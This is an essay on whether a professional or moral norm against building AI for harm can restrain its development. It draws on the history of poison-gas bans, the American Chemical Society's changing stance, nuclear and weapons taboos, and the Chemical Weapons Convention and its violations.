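# Can a norm against building AI for harm hold back its development? The record of bans, professional codes and stigma against weapons

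## What such a norm would forbid, and how to tell whether it works

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict when engines will fail, sort images and, in some weapons, pick targets. Many AI researchers, and some companies that sell AI, believe nobody should build it to hurt people, and some of them have signed pledges saying so. Their belief is a norm, a shared expectation about what members of a group should not do, whether or not the law also forbids it. History can partly answer whether such a norm can hold back development, because people have tried to hold back poison gas, germ weapons, nuclear tests, human cloning, blinding lasers and landmines, with very uneven results.

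Comparing those attempts with AI is difficult because "AI should not hurt people" can mean at least three different rules, and because a weapon can go unused for reasons other than moral objections.

### Three rules under one name

One version of the norm, the purpose rule, forbids AI whose main purpose is to injure people. A company could still sell translation software or a payroll system to an army.

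Another forbids AI that kills without a human decision. It covers autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, used nearly the same definition. Human Rights Watch (2016) urged governments to write the rule into a binding treaty as a pre-emptive ban, agreed before anyone had used such a weapon in war.

The most sweeping version is a refusal to work for armed forces at all.

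A weapon can break one of these rules and follow another. A missile whose software recognises a tank but fires only on an officer's order breaks the purpose rule and follows the human-decision rule. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself arguably does the reverse.

The purpose rule is the hardest of the three to apply, though it sounds the most reasonable. Software that finds vehicles in aerial photographs could help a city planner count traffic, a relief agency find passable roads after a flood, or an army analyst search for tanks, and a drone maker could connect it to a warhead. The code could be almost identical in all four cases. Such software is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or equipment serves both peaceful and harmful ends. Only the drone has injury as its main purpose, and even there the programmers can truthfully say that their own part finds vehicles.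 Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, list image processing and predictive maintenance among the military uses of AI that are not weapons. They add that such uses could still make an army more effective in battle, for instance by speeding up its decisions.

Purpose tests have a respectable precedent in law. In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, Crootof (2015) notes that the treaty rule on blinding lasers covers only lasers whose primary purpose is to blind, not those that blind incidentally, and thinks this narrowness helped the rule succeed. But the rule's drafters were dealing with a finished weapon. A vehicle recogniser is a component, and its makers may not know what it will be used in.

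The human-decision rule has a different weakness, which Crootof also describes. If the definition of autonomy is very demanding, it excludes the systems that armies already have or will soon have, so states can sign without changing anything. States won't sign if the definition is so loose that it covers weapons they consider necessary. Refusing all military work is the easiest rule to check, since one only needs to know who the customer is. But it also rules out software for a military hospital, and it does little about a model that anyone can download without a contract.

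### Law, codes and stigma

A norm can take several forms, which bind different people. A legal ban is a treaty or national law that forbids using, possessing or developing something. A professional code is a rule that a profession, a scientific society or an employer sets for the work of its members or employees. Stigma is moral disgust or disgrace attached to a weapon or practice, which damages the reputations of those who use or make it.

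Scharre and Lamberth, who reviewed attempts at arms control from antiquity onwards, conclude that an agreement's legal status has had little or no bearing on whether it succeeded. States bombed undefended cities in the Second World War in breach of binding law. Yet they have kept to the Australia Group, an informal arrangement from 1985 under which countries restrict exports useful for making chemical and biological weapons. Scharre and Lamberth think treaties still help, mainly by making clear to every party what is forbidden.

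Professional codes depend on voluntary compliance. Aidinoff and Kaiser recount in *We've Been Here Before* that the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues in 1939 to stop publishing results on nuclear fission, but some refused and he could not compel them. The partial silence had an unintended effect in the Soviet Union, where Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed that papers on fission had become scarce in a leading American journal. They took this as confirmation of their suspicions and pressed Soviet officials harder to take the subject seriously.

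The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?* argues that norms stigmatising a controversial weapon do not always prevent its use or transfer, but do raise the political stakes, because leaders have to defend their choice to sceptical audiences as necessary or exceptional.

Norms also differ in which activity they condemn. Scharre and Lamberth sort arms control by the stage at which it applies: access to the underlying technology, development and production, the number of weapons a state may hold, or use in war. Research and development can continue under a norm against use. In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, Legro (1994) uses "taboo" to mean that using a means of warfare is stigmatized, without implying that armed forces have stopped thinking about it or planning for it.

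Much of the scholarship on weapons taboos concerns the use of weapons. A norm against building AI for harm has to influence engineers years before their product is used, when they can see no victims and may not know what it will do.

### What can happen to the work

If such a norm takes hold in a group, the activity it condemns may stop, slow down, move elsewhere, continue in secret, or carry on as before.

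The first two outcomes are restraint, which means less of an activity than there would have been without the norm. Nobody can observe how much there would have been without it. Military AI could grow every year and still be restrained if it would otherwise have grown faster.

Japan is an extreme case of slowing. Scharre and Lamberth describe how the Tokugawa government, which took power in 1603 after a long civil war, ordered all gunsmiths to move to one city and then paid them salaries whether they made guns or not. Orders settled at a few dozen large guns in even years and 250 to 300 small ones in odd years, in a country with about half a million samurai. Some gunsmiths turned to making swords. No law ever banned firearms. Samurai culture was hostile to guns, but one government also controlled every workshop, so it is difficult to say how much of the slowing came from the norm and how much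 from the salaries. The effect on technology is clear, since the cannons on the Japanese coast were more than 200 years old when an American fleet arrived in 1853.

The crossbow is the standard example of a norm that had no effect. Two popes condemned the weapon, at least for use against Christians, in 1097 and 1139, but it was widely used by the end of the twelfth century.

An observer can easily mistake two outcomes between these extremes for success. Displacement means that the activity moves to other people, places or forms instead of stopping. If a company's engineers refuse a military contract and a competitor accepts it, the company's own records show restraint, but the total amount of such work worldwide has not changed. Scharre and Lamberth warn of a similar effect from export controls, since a country that loses access to a vital technology may redouble its efforts to make its own.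 Concealment means that the activity continues in secret, which is what people usually mean when they say a ban drives something underground.

Telling the five outcomes apart requires knowing how much work was done, who did it, where, and how openly. For most of the historical cases, at least one of these is poorly documented.

### Why an unused weapon proves little

The usual evidence that a weapons norm works is that nobody used the weapon. By itself this is weak.

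Armies may have given up a weapon because it was of little use. Crootof observes that most failed bans targeted extremely effective weapons that could do something no other weapon of the time could. Scharre and Lamberth find that many successful bans covered weapons of no great value. If armies gave up mainly weapons they did not want, the norm explains little of their restraint.

Or the users may have feared retaliation. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a bayonet with a saw-toothed back edge after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers who carried it. The disgust was real, but the German army seems to have acted to protect its own men. Scharre and Lamberth likewise attribute Hitler's early reluctance to bomb British cities to fear that Britain would respond in kind.

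The informative cases are those in which a state did not use a weapon that would have been useful, even though the enemy could not reply in kind. Price and Tannenwald's *Norms and Deterrence* collects several. The United States had a near-monopoly on nuclear weapons for about a decade and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Dien Bien Phu without using one. Britain did not use them in the Falklands, nor the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. But Price and Tannenwald also mention other possible reasons for this restraint: a shortage of bombs, doubts about their military effect, the opinion of allies, and luck.

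A norm can also make a weapon less useful. Legro notes that armed forces fund the methods they favour, which then look more practical than the methods they have underfunded. Price and Tannenwald argue that stigma helped keep armies unready for gas in the Second World War. So when a critic says that armies never used a weapon because it did not work well, the norm may be why it did not work well.

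Secrecy distorts the record in a more predictable direction, because a state that secretly breaks a ban is counted as keeping it until someone reveals the breach. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security arrangements and the known breaches of each. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal process for verification (inspection or monitoring to check whether a ban is kept), and it failed to detect a Soviet programme that defectors later exposed. Inspectors do not remove the problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency exists partly to find secret nuclear work, but an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's in 2002.

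Some violations are never discovered, so norms tend to look stronger in the record than they were. A treaty without inspectors can look better kept than one with them because fewer people are looking for violations. The record can also make a norm look weaker than it was, because a project that a scientist dropped at the idea stage leaves no file for a historian to find. Nobody knows how large either error is, so a count of known violations is a poor measure of a norm's strength.

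The first bias is likely to be worse with AI. A "smart" bomb can look just like a "dumb" one, as Scharre and Lamberth note, and a state could change the software after an inspection. Crootof cites conflicting reports about the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun, as evidence that outsiders already struggle to tell how autonomous a weapon is.

### Three explanations of restraint

Scholars disagree about why states sometimes hold back. Three of their explanations make predictions different enough to test against the historical cases.

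Price and Tannenwald defend the moral taboo. They note that horror at nuclear weapons did not follow automatically from what the bombs did. Americans widely supported the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which caused less destruction than the firestorms in Tokyo some months before. The stigma came later, with the much larger thermonuclear bomb, and then spread to nuclear explosives of every size and purpose. In the 1970s someone proposed generating electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns to make steam. The strategist Thomas Schelling recalled seeing the idea "unanimously dismissed without argument", a reaction that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning does not produce. On this theory a taboo shapes which options leaders consider in the first place and draws on their sense of what a civilised state does.

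The theory predicts that a stigmatised weapon will often stay unused even where it would help and no one could retaliate. It also predicts that prohibitions will cover whole categories of weapons, with little regard for how much harm a particular weapon would do. Price and Tannenwald call the taboo a necessary condition for the pattern of non-use, but say it worked together with other causes. In later work, Tannenwald argues that the nuclear taboo reinforced deterrence and also produced restraint where deterrence did not operate.

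It is less clear what would refute this, because almost any history is consistent with a norm that states sometimes obey and sometimes break. Price and Tannenwald concede that they did not study taboos that failed to appear, though they mention one case. No taboo on machine guns arose in the First World War, even though all the armies would have gained from one. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, adds that a taboo can stop restraining an individual leader when it conflicts with another norm, and gives the example of an American general who proposed using gas against Japan in 1945.

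Legro argues that military culture, the beliefs an armed service holds about the right way to fight, explains why some limits on warfare lasted longer than others. Between the wars, governments condemned submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians, and the use of gas. In the Second World War, the limits on submarines collapsed almost at once and the limits on bombing held for a time before collapsing, but Britain and Germany never used gas against each other. If stigma decided whether such limits held, the three should have fared more alike.

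The sinking of the *Athenia* shows how a navy's training can undermine orders for restraint. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine torpedoed the British passenger liner and 112 people died. Hitler had ordered strict restraint to avoid antagonising Britain and the United States. The evening was clear, and the submarine came close enough for its crew to see that the ship had lifeboats and no guns. Legro attributes the captain's "mistake" to training: German submariners learned to be aggressive and never miss an opportunity, but were not drilled in telling one kind of ship from another. The British navy had a low opinion of submarine war on trade, and one of its submarine crews let a German liner pass despite having strong reasons to fire.

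The theory predicts that a service's restraint depends on what it already believes about how to win. Officers will develop a weapon that fits those beliefs, plan for its use and treat an accident as the enemy's provocation, but they will neglect a weapon that does not fit and explain accidents away. A norm against a weapon no service wants would then look very successful, even if it had changed nothing. Legro built the theory to explain why accidents do or do not escalate. Applying it to research budgets is an extension, though a natural one, given what Legro writes about how money is allocated.

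The remaining explanation weighs military value against feasibility. Its raw material is two lists by legal scholars. The list of Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, has six criteria:

- effectiveness
- novelty
- how widely forces have deployed the weapon
- whether military hospitals can treat the wounds
- how far the weapon upsets the social or military order
- notoriety

Effective, widely deployed weapons that cause treatable wounds tend to be hard to regulate, while notoriety makes a weapon easier to regulate. Under Crootof's eight criteria, an outright ban does better if the weapon causes needless suffering or strikes indiscriminately, if it has shown little military value, and if other means can do the same job. It also helps if the ban is clear and narrow, if it builds on earlier rules, if the public cares, and if the states that matter commit to it.

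Scharre and Lamberth reduce these to two factors, desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its perceived horribleness, which may lie in the injuries it causes, its indiscriminate effects or the threat it poses to the political order. Feasibility depends on whether the line is clear, whether states can comply in practice, whether they can see that others comply, and how many states have to agree. Military value counts most. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones, but they are so much more useful that states have kept them.

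This account predicts that a norm will hold if the weapon is of modest value and the limit is simple, and that a total ban will outlast one that allows use in certain circumstances. It also predicts that the norm will collapse if the weapon becomes more valuable. Crootof's example is bombing from the air, which states were fairly willing to forbid when it was done from balloons, but far less willing once they had aeroplanes.

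Scharre and Lamberth directly contradict the taboo theory on retaliation. They write that fear of reprisal restrains armies in the heat of war, and "international opprobrium" does not. They are not quite consistent, since elsewhere they allow that internal norms of appropriateness can also hold a state back. Their idea of "perceived horribleness" also brings in stigma indirectly. They admit that people's sense of which weapons are inhumane is not always logical and depends heavily on older prohibitions, such as the ancient ones against poison. The two camps are therefore closer than they first appear. They differ on what happens when a useful weapon could be used against an enemy who cannot retaliate, and when a stigmatised weapon suddenly becomes much more useful.

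Both lists gave discouraging results for autonomous weapons. Crootof found in 2015 that only one of the eight criteria, the strength of the civil society campaign, favoured a ban. Watts judged a year later that states were unlikely to accept meaningful specific regulation in the immediate future. But both were assessing the prospects for treaties, whereas a norm among AI researchers would first have to influence whether an engineer takes a particular job. Their assessments, like the theories of taboo and military culture, are little help in predicting that.

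### What nuclear history can teach about AI

Any argument from old weapons to AI relies on analogy, and the most popular analogy is nuclear. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They fall into four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

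The main objection Hatz reports to comparing AI with nuclear weapons is that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy. Critics add that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies lead its development, and that people disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even when the two things are not closely alike. Nuclear history gives scholars a vocabulary for strategic rivalry. It also makes radical proposals respectable, because serious people once considered handing all dangerous nuclear activity to an international body. Scholars can also learn from that plan's failure, since one work in the review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance.

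That is a fair defence of the analogy as a source of ideas, but it helps less with the question of whether a norm restrains development, because that argument depends on the cases being alike. Hatz's review also left out works that made no recommendations for AI governance, so an author who concluded that nuclear history teaches nothing would probably not appear among the 43. Some of the works Hatz covers acknowledge the deeper problem that nuclear history happened only once and nobody can rerun it without the norm.

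Aidinoff and Kaiser recommend using several precedents at once and noting where each fails to fit, which seems the better course. Scharre and Lamberth partly answer the general-purpose objection. They grant that a pledge of "no AI" would be as hopeless as one of "no industrialization" would have been in the late nineteenth century, but states of that period tried to restrict particular military products of general-purpose technologies, and sometimes succeeded. Governments singled out poison gas, for example, even though chemistry was as general-purpose as anything in the industrial age. The limits on submarines and aircraft failed because of how those weapons worked in war, not because they were hard to define or had civilian uses.

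## Poison gas

Governments first tried to forbid gas before any army had it. At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, they promised not to use projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The promise was both a pre-emptive ban and a purpose rule, but it left a gap because it covered gas only when a projectile carried it. Price and Tannenwald write that delegates accepted the ban largely because they thought it would matter little. It bound its parties only in wars among themselves, and stopped applying as soon as a country outside the agreement joined the fighting. The United States refused to sign. Its naval delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, saw no reason to object to gas when everyone accepted torpedoes that drowned hundreds of sailors at night.

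### Chemists build the weapon

On 22 April 1915 German troops released chlorine from cylinders against French positions near Ypres in Belgium. The 1899 Hague declaration on gas covered only projectiles, so German officials could claim that using cylinders did not violate its wording. They also argued that gas was no crueller than tearing soldiers apart with howitzers, which amounted to denying any reason for a ban.

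The chemist Fritz Haber, who ran a leading research institute in Berlin, had urged the army to use gas and went to the front to direct the attack. He recruited younger scientists, among them James Franck, Gustav Hertz and Otto Hahn, who all later won Nobel Prizes. Hahn recalled objecting that the Hague agreement forbade gas. Haber replied that the French had used it first, in rifle ammunition, and that it would save lives by ending the war sooner. The physicist Max Born refused to take part, but few others did. In 1919 Haber received a Nobel Prize for his earlier work on ammonia.

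Chemists elsewhere joined in just as readily. Victor Grignard, already a Nobel laureate, worked on gas for France. In the United States, the Bureau of Mines had enlisted 118 chemists by the end of May 1917, from 21 university laboratories, three companies and three federal agencies. By 1918 all the main armies on the Western Front used gas routinely. The declaration had not restrained research on gas or its use, and some of the most distinguished chemists led the work.

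Price and Tannenwald argue that the gas bans of the 1920s were possible only because diplomats could present them as reaffirming the 1899 declaration, even though it had been broken. Without that precedent, they argue, diplomats would probably not have agreed on a new rule.

### A ban on use but not possession

The gas lobby also helped its opponents by accident. After the war, chemical companies in Britain and the United States wanted tariffs, and the armies' gas departments wanted to survive, so both spread wildly exaggerated accounts of what gas would do in the next war. Price and Tannenwald think this propaganda put a ban back on the agenda. Nobody contradicted it, because opponents of gas were spreading the same frightening picture.

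At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts advised treating gas like any other weapon and forbidding its use only against cities and other large groups of civilians. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on first use anyway. The Senate approved the treaty 72 to 0, but it never took effect because France objected to its clauses on submarines.

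Three years later, at a conference in Geneva on the arms trade, the American delegation proposed banning exports of gas. States without a chemical industry protested that this would leave gas to the states that could make their own. The conference agreed instead to ban the use of gas and, at Poland's suggestion, extended the ban to bacteriological warfare. Delegates signed the Geneva Protocol on 17 June 1925.

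The Geneva Protocol is barely a page long. It has no inspectors or penalties, and it doesn't limit research, production or stocks. Many states joined on condition that they could reply in kind if an enemy used gas, so in practice they promised only not to use it first. The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026), a centenary paper, counts 146 parties and argues that condemning the use of these weapons laid the foundation for eliminating them decades later. That is a fair claim about the long run, but for roughly the first seventy years a government could stockpile gas without breaking the protocol.

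### The American Chemical Society against the treaty

Less than seven weeks after the protocol was signed, the American Chemical Society, the main professional body of American chemists, resolved to oppose it. The Auckland Star's *Poison in War* (1925), a wire report, says that more than a thousand members in Los Angeles declared the ban a menace to humanity and to the safety of the United States. They argued that giving up gas meant replacing a humane method with "the old butchery". They also complained that ratification would hamper research for national defence.

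The society then wrote to every senator, arguing that any effective weapon would be used even if a treaty banned it. Its powerful allies included the army's Chemical Warfare Service under General Amos Fries, the chemical industry and several veterans' groups, according to the online exhibit *U.S. Ratification Failure*. The American Legion, a veterans' organisation whose members had faced gas, called it "one of the most humane weapons of warfare". President Calvin Coolidge's administration did little to prepare its case for ratification. After a short debate in December 1926, the State Department withdrew the protocol without a vote, and the United States did not ratify it until 1975.

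The chemists had an interest in the outcome. At least 500 members of the society had served in the wartime gas service, which was now trying to avoid abolition. But the evidence of the day gave their argument some support. According to British army figures that historians now contest, about 3 per cent of gas casualties had died, compared with 40 per cent of those hurt by other weapons, and doctors still knew little about the lasting injuries. Many chemists seem to have sincerely believed they were defending the lesser evil.

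American chemists had a norm that favoured work on gas weapons, and they expected one another to help the country prepare. The people who understood gas best were among its most effective advocates, which counts against the hope that a profession will restrain a technology because its members best understand the dangers.

*Geneva Protocol on Chemical Warfare*, a reference article, notes that American presidents abided by the protocol despite its defeat and that the armed forces acquired no toxic agents between 1922 and 1937. Research continued, and the Chemical Warfare Service, whose annual budget averaged about $1.2 million around 1930, advertised the insecticides and dyes that came out of its work. Stigma probably discouraged gas purchases, but peacetime armies bought little of anything in those years.

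The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to make or import any poison gas, which led it to hide its gas programme and move part of it to Spain and the Soviet Union. Hugo Stoltzenberg, a chemist and associate of Haber, helped Spain build a gas factory in the 1920s, and Spain used gas against rebels in Morocco. The German army also secretly tested gas with Soviet forces on a range in Russia.

The American Chemical Society changed its position in September 1970, when its board and council passed a resolution urging the Senate to ratify the protocol. Alan C. Nixon (1973), the society's president at the time, quotes the resolution, which expressly replaced the one of 3 August 1925. The timing suggests that the society was following the government. President Richard Nixon had announced in November 1969 that he would send the protocol back to the Senate, and the resolution explicitly supports that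 decision.

In 1973, though, the society went further than the government, which held that the protocol did not cover tear gas or herbicides, both of which American forces had used in Vietnam. The society's board voted, with one dissent, for ratification without any such exception. Charles Price, a chemist and former president of the society, made the case to individual senators. In Price (1974), a letter to a senator who had been connected with the army's chemical corps, he describes both changes of position and asks for support. His sharpest argument, in a further letter from the American Chemical Society (1974), is that the administration's own new policy already ruled out nearly everything American forces had done with these chemicals in Vietnam, so the exception preserved almost nothing of military use and permanently weakened the treaty. The administration kept its reading of the protocol,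 but President Gerald Ford renounced most wartime uses of tear gas and herbicides as a matter of policy.

Vietnam had by then changed how Americans saw chemical warfare, and opposing the treaty no longer looked patriotic once a president supported it. Independence from industry does not explain the society's change, because about 60 per cent of its 109,000 members worked for companies in 1974.

### Why gas stayed off European battlefields

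The armies of the Second World War expected gas attacks. Britain issued tens of millions of masks to civilians, and all the main powers had stocks of gas or factories to make it. Yet neither Britain nor Germany used gas against the other's forces.

Legro compares gas with the two other practices that governments had condemned between the wars. The comparison is useful because the countries, the war and the stakes were the same.

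| Practice | British forces | German forces | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | The navy thought little of the method | Submarine crews trained for it | Germany dropped most limits within weeks, Britain in spring 1940 |
| Bombing of civilians | The air force had built its doctrine on it | The air force was less committed to it | Britain answered a stray raid on London by bombing Berlin, and the limits collapsed |
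| Gas | The army disliked it and the air force preferred other bombs | It suited fast offensives badly | Neither side used it against the other |

British officers disliked gas partly because in the First World War it had brought civilian chemists onto their battlefield and given special privileges to the companies that handled it. The interwar army was a loose set of regiments that looked down on technical officers, and the men under the artillery director in charge of gas were more interested in their horses. The air force objected less, but it would not divert money or bomb loads from high explosives and incendiaries. German doctrine relied on rapid breakthroughs and encirclement, and gas would have clogged supply lines. Gas also needed central control, while the German army left decisions to commanders on the spot.

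Legro's best evidence is a series of incidents that could have started a gas war. In September 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło used mustard gas and killed several Germans. German commanders assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and General Franz Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In 1941 the German army received five reports of Soviet gas attacks and had twelve soldiers with mustard gas wounds, but decided it lacked objective evidence. At Anzio in Italy a German shell hit an Allied depot, and a cloud of gas drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander sent word that it was an accident, and the German commander believed him.

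The worst of these accidents happened at Bari, in southern Italy, in December 1943. German bombs hit an American supply ship that was secretly carrying mustard gas in case Germany used gas first. The raid killed some 1,000 civilians as well as soldiers, many of them through contaminated water and air. The Allies censored the medical reports. When they saw the secret would come out, they prepared a statement that they would not use gas first.

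Three standard theories predict that such incidents would spread, because war is too confused for limits to last, because each side fears a surprise attack and strikes first, or because armed forces always want to use everything they have. Instead, officers on both sides tried hard to believe the innocent explanation. By contrast, when a bomb fell on London by mistake, the British air force treated it as the start of the bombing it already wanted to carry out.

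Officers overlooked accidents, but this does not prove that political leaders would never have chosen gas deliberately. Fear also explains some of the same behaviour. In 1940, when British commanders in the Middle East thought that Italy was preparing to use gas in Ethiopia, the War Office refused to threaten retaliation because a threat might show Germany that Britain was afraid of a gas war. In 1942 the army ignored good evidence of Japanese gas attacks in China because British retaliation might have led to gas attacks on India. Legro answers that British chiefs still refused to accept such evidence in 1944, when India was no longer in danger, which supports the theory but is only one episode.

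In July 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs for a cold calculation of whether using gas would be worthwhile, and dismissed the moral question as absurd. The chiefs thought gas a poor weapon and talked him out of it. The air force did not want to lose its conventional bomb loads, and the planners expected Germany to retaliate.

Deterrence must have played some part in Germany's restraint too. German chemists looking for insecticides had discovered nerve agents, far deadlier than anything the Allies had, and German factories made thousands of tonnes. By the usual account, an industrial adviser told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies probably had them as well. The Allies had none, so part of what deterred Germany was a false belief. By then Germany was also losing control of the air over its own cities and would have suffered badly in an exchange of gas attacks.

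Price and Tannenwald accept that both sides feared retaliation, but ask why that fear stopped gas when it did not stop firebombing. They answer that decades of condemnation had set gas apart, so everyone recognised its first use as a threshold. This seems partly right. It was hard to say which raid had made bombing unrestricted, but everyone would know when the first gas shell landed. Yet a government whose cities are already being firebombed can rationally fear gas attacks as well, whether or not anyone thinks gas is especially wicked. The threat of retaliation deterred governments from crossing a threshold that stigma and law had made clear.

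The restraint also applied only on the battlefield. The same German state that kept gas from its front lines murdered huge numbers of people who could not retaliate, most of them Jews, in gas chambers.

### Japan and General Marshall

The Pacific war is a better test of stigma, because deterrence was much weaker. Price and Tannenwald note that gas would have been enormously effective against Japanese soldiers dug into caves and tunnels, and that the United States did not have to fear retaliation in kind. Some risk remained, because Japan could have used more gas against China. The United States still did not use gas. Legro points out that the distinction between gas and other weapons had little logic, since the same American forces burned men alive in those caves with flamethrowers.

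President Franklin Roosevelt said in June 1943 that the United States would use gas only if an enemy did so first. Roosevelt died in April 1945. On 29 May, during the costly battle for Okinawa, General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, suggested to Secretary of War Henry Stimson that the United States try gas in a limited way against pockets of resistance on outlying islands, to sicken the defenders until they could no longer fight. He argued that gas was no less humane than phosphorus or flamethrowers and need not be used against civilians. He thought public opinion could be managed.

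Marshall's proposal to use gas is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the taboo theory, in which the taboo keeps leaders from even considering gas. He was the most respected soldier in Washington, he was not reckless, and he knew about the stigma. Dolan's explanation, that another obligation overrode the taboo, fits the circumstances well. Marshall also had a duty to the American soldiers who were dying in large numbers, and the stigma alone could not settle which obligation came first.

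The proposal to use gas against Japan was not adopted, but that is weak evidence for the taboo. Reversing Roosevelt's declared policy would have required a decision by the new president, Harry Truman. Gas stocks and trained troops were not in place, partly because nobody had planned to use them. The policy against first use thus made gas slow and awkward to adopt, and the war ended in August before it was used. If the invasion of Japan had gone ahead in November, the United States might have used gas. The same government dropped two atomic bombs, which did not yet carry a comparable stigma.

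### Those outside the protection

The norm gave least protection to people whom the attacker regarded as inferior and who could not retaliate. Italy used gas when it invaded Ethiopia in 1935–36, although it had joined the protocol, and argued that the Ethiopians did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation. Japan, which had signed but not ratified the protocol, used gas in China from 1937. Price and Tannenwald find this distinction between civilised and uncivilised nations in the norm's history. The 1899 declaration protected only the states that had joined it, and joining was one of the ways European powers recognised one another as civilised.

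Iraq used gas on a large scale in its war with Iran in the 1980s and against its own Kurdish population, killing up to 5,000 people in the town of Halabja in March 1988. It denied using gas until the last year of the war, then pleaded self-defence while saying it supported the general rule against such weapons. Price and Tannenwald take this as a sign that the norm had grown stronger. In 1926 an American senator could openly recommend gas as a kinder way of defeating a "savage race", but sixty years later not even Saddam Hussein's government argued that gas was humane.

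That is a real change in what governments will say in public, but it did little for the people of Halabja, and other governments did little to punish Iraq. American Legion (2013), an article published by the veterans' group that had once opposed the protocol, contrasts the Reagan administration, which played down Iraq's use of gas, with the Obama administration's loud response to Syria's. It argues that breaches of a taboo become routine unless someone upholds it afterwards. The war did produce one useful legal tool, a procedure the United Nations set up in 1987 for the Secretary-General to investigate alleged chemical and biological attacks. The Trench traces the procedure's legal basis to the protocol.

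### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The United States and the Soviet Union each built stocks of tens of thousands of tonnes during the Cold War without breaking the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned only the use of chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, bans its members from developing, producing, acquiring, keeping, transferring or using chemical weapons, or helping anyone else to do so. Members must destroy the weapons they have and the factories that made them. They may use tear gas for policing but not as a method of warfare. The convention has 193 members. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither.

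The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by their purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and amounts that fit that purpose. Chlorine is therefore lawful at a waterworks but not in a bomb. The rule is workable partly because quantity is evidence of intention, so inspectors have reason to suspect a plant that holds a hundred times the chlorine it needs. Inspectors of software would lack this evidence, since a program can be copied without limit.

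Verification begins with each member declaring its weapons, its former weapons factories, and the civilian plants that handle chemicals on three lists. The strictest list covers chemicals with almost no peaceful use. A state may hold no more than a tonne of these in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. Chemicals on the second list have more commercial use, and those on the third have more still. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch the destruction of weapons and visit a sample of the civilian plants.

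Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state at short notice. This is the treaty's strongest power, but no member has ever used it, even over Syria, because a government that demands an inspection and finds nothing embarrasses itself and invites a demand in return.

Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. The original deadline for destroying them was 2007, which could be extended to 2012. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023, when inspectors confirmed the destruction of the world's last declared stock.

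The convention was not the only reason countries destroyed their chemical weapons. The American Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the country's old stock in 1985, during the negotiations, because the weapons were ageing and hazardous to store. This partly fits Scharre and Lamberth's explanation that states give up weapons of modest value. But the convention turned a national disposal programme into a mutual obligation that other states could check, and it kept Russia and the United States working on the expensive destruction of their stocks for two decades.

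The legal ban on chemical weapons also changed what the chemical profession formally expects of its members. In 2015 chemists from more than 20 countries, working with the OPCW, wrote The Hague Ethical Guidelines. Under these, achievements in chemistry should benefit people and the environment, and chemists should guard against misuse, teach students about it and report it. In 2016 the American Chemical Society, which had lobbied for gas in 1925, helped to organise a global code of ethics based on the guidelines. Neither text provides a way to punish chemists who ignore it. Both were written nearly two decades after the ban took effect, so they can hardly have produced it.

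### Violations since 1997

Syria is the gravest case. A sarin nerve agent attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed 1,429 people in August 2013, by the American government's count. Syria joined the convention within weeks, under threat of American air strikes, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction, but it continued to use chemical weapons. International investigators blamed its forces for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and for several chlorine attacks, including one that killed 43 people in Douma in 2018. They also attributed some mustard agent attacks to Islamic State.

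Chlorine suited a government that wanted to cheat, because it is a common industrial chemical and joining the convention did not oblige Syria to give it up. Syria's declaration was also incomplete. Inspectors had raised 26 questions about it by the time Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and 19 remained open. In 2025 the OPCW's director-general visited Damascus, and the new authorities promised to cooperate. The OPCW said it had information about more than 100 sites that might have been involved in the old programme, several times the number Syria had declared. The convention led to the removal of a large stock, but inspectors failed to detect, or could not prove, a good deal of concealment.

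In September 2017 the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed its declared stock of chemical weapons. Six months later, Russian agents tried to kill the former intelligence officer Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, with a nerve agent of the Novichok family. Skripal and his daughter survived (Horschig and Tezcür, 2021, *Chemical Weapons and the Hierarchy of Victims*). A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after handling a discarded bottle of the poison. In 2020 a similar agent nearly killed the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia denies responsibility for both attacks.

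In 1992 Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist in the Soviet and then Russian programme, revealed that the programme had developed a new family of nerve agents, the Novichoks, while Moscow's diplomats were negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russian authorities arrested him. The convention's members added Novichok agents to its strictest list only in 2019, after the Salisbury poisoning.

North Korea, which has not joined the convention, is widely held responsible for killing Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of its leader, with the nerve agent VX at Kuala Lumpur airport in 2017. An assassination requires only a small amount, which a system that accounts for tonnes is unlikely to find in advance.

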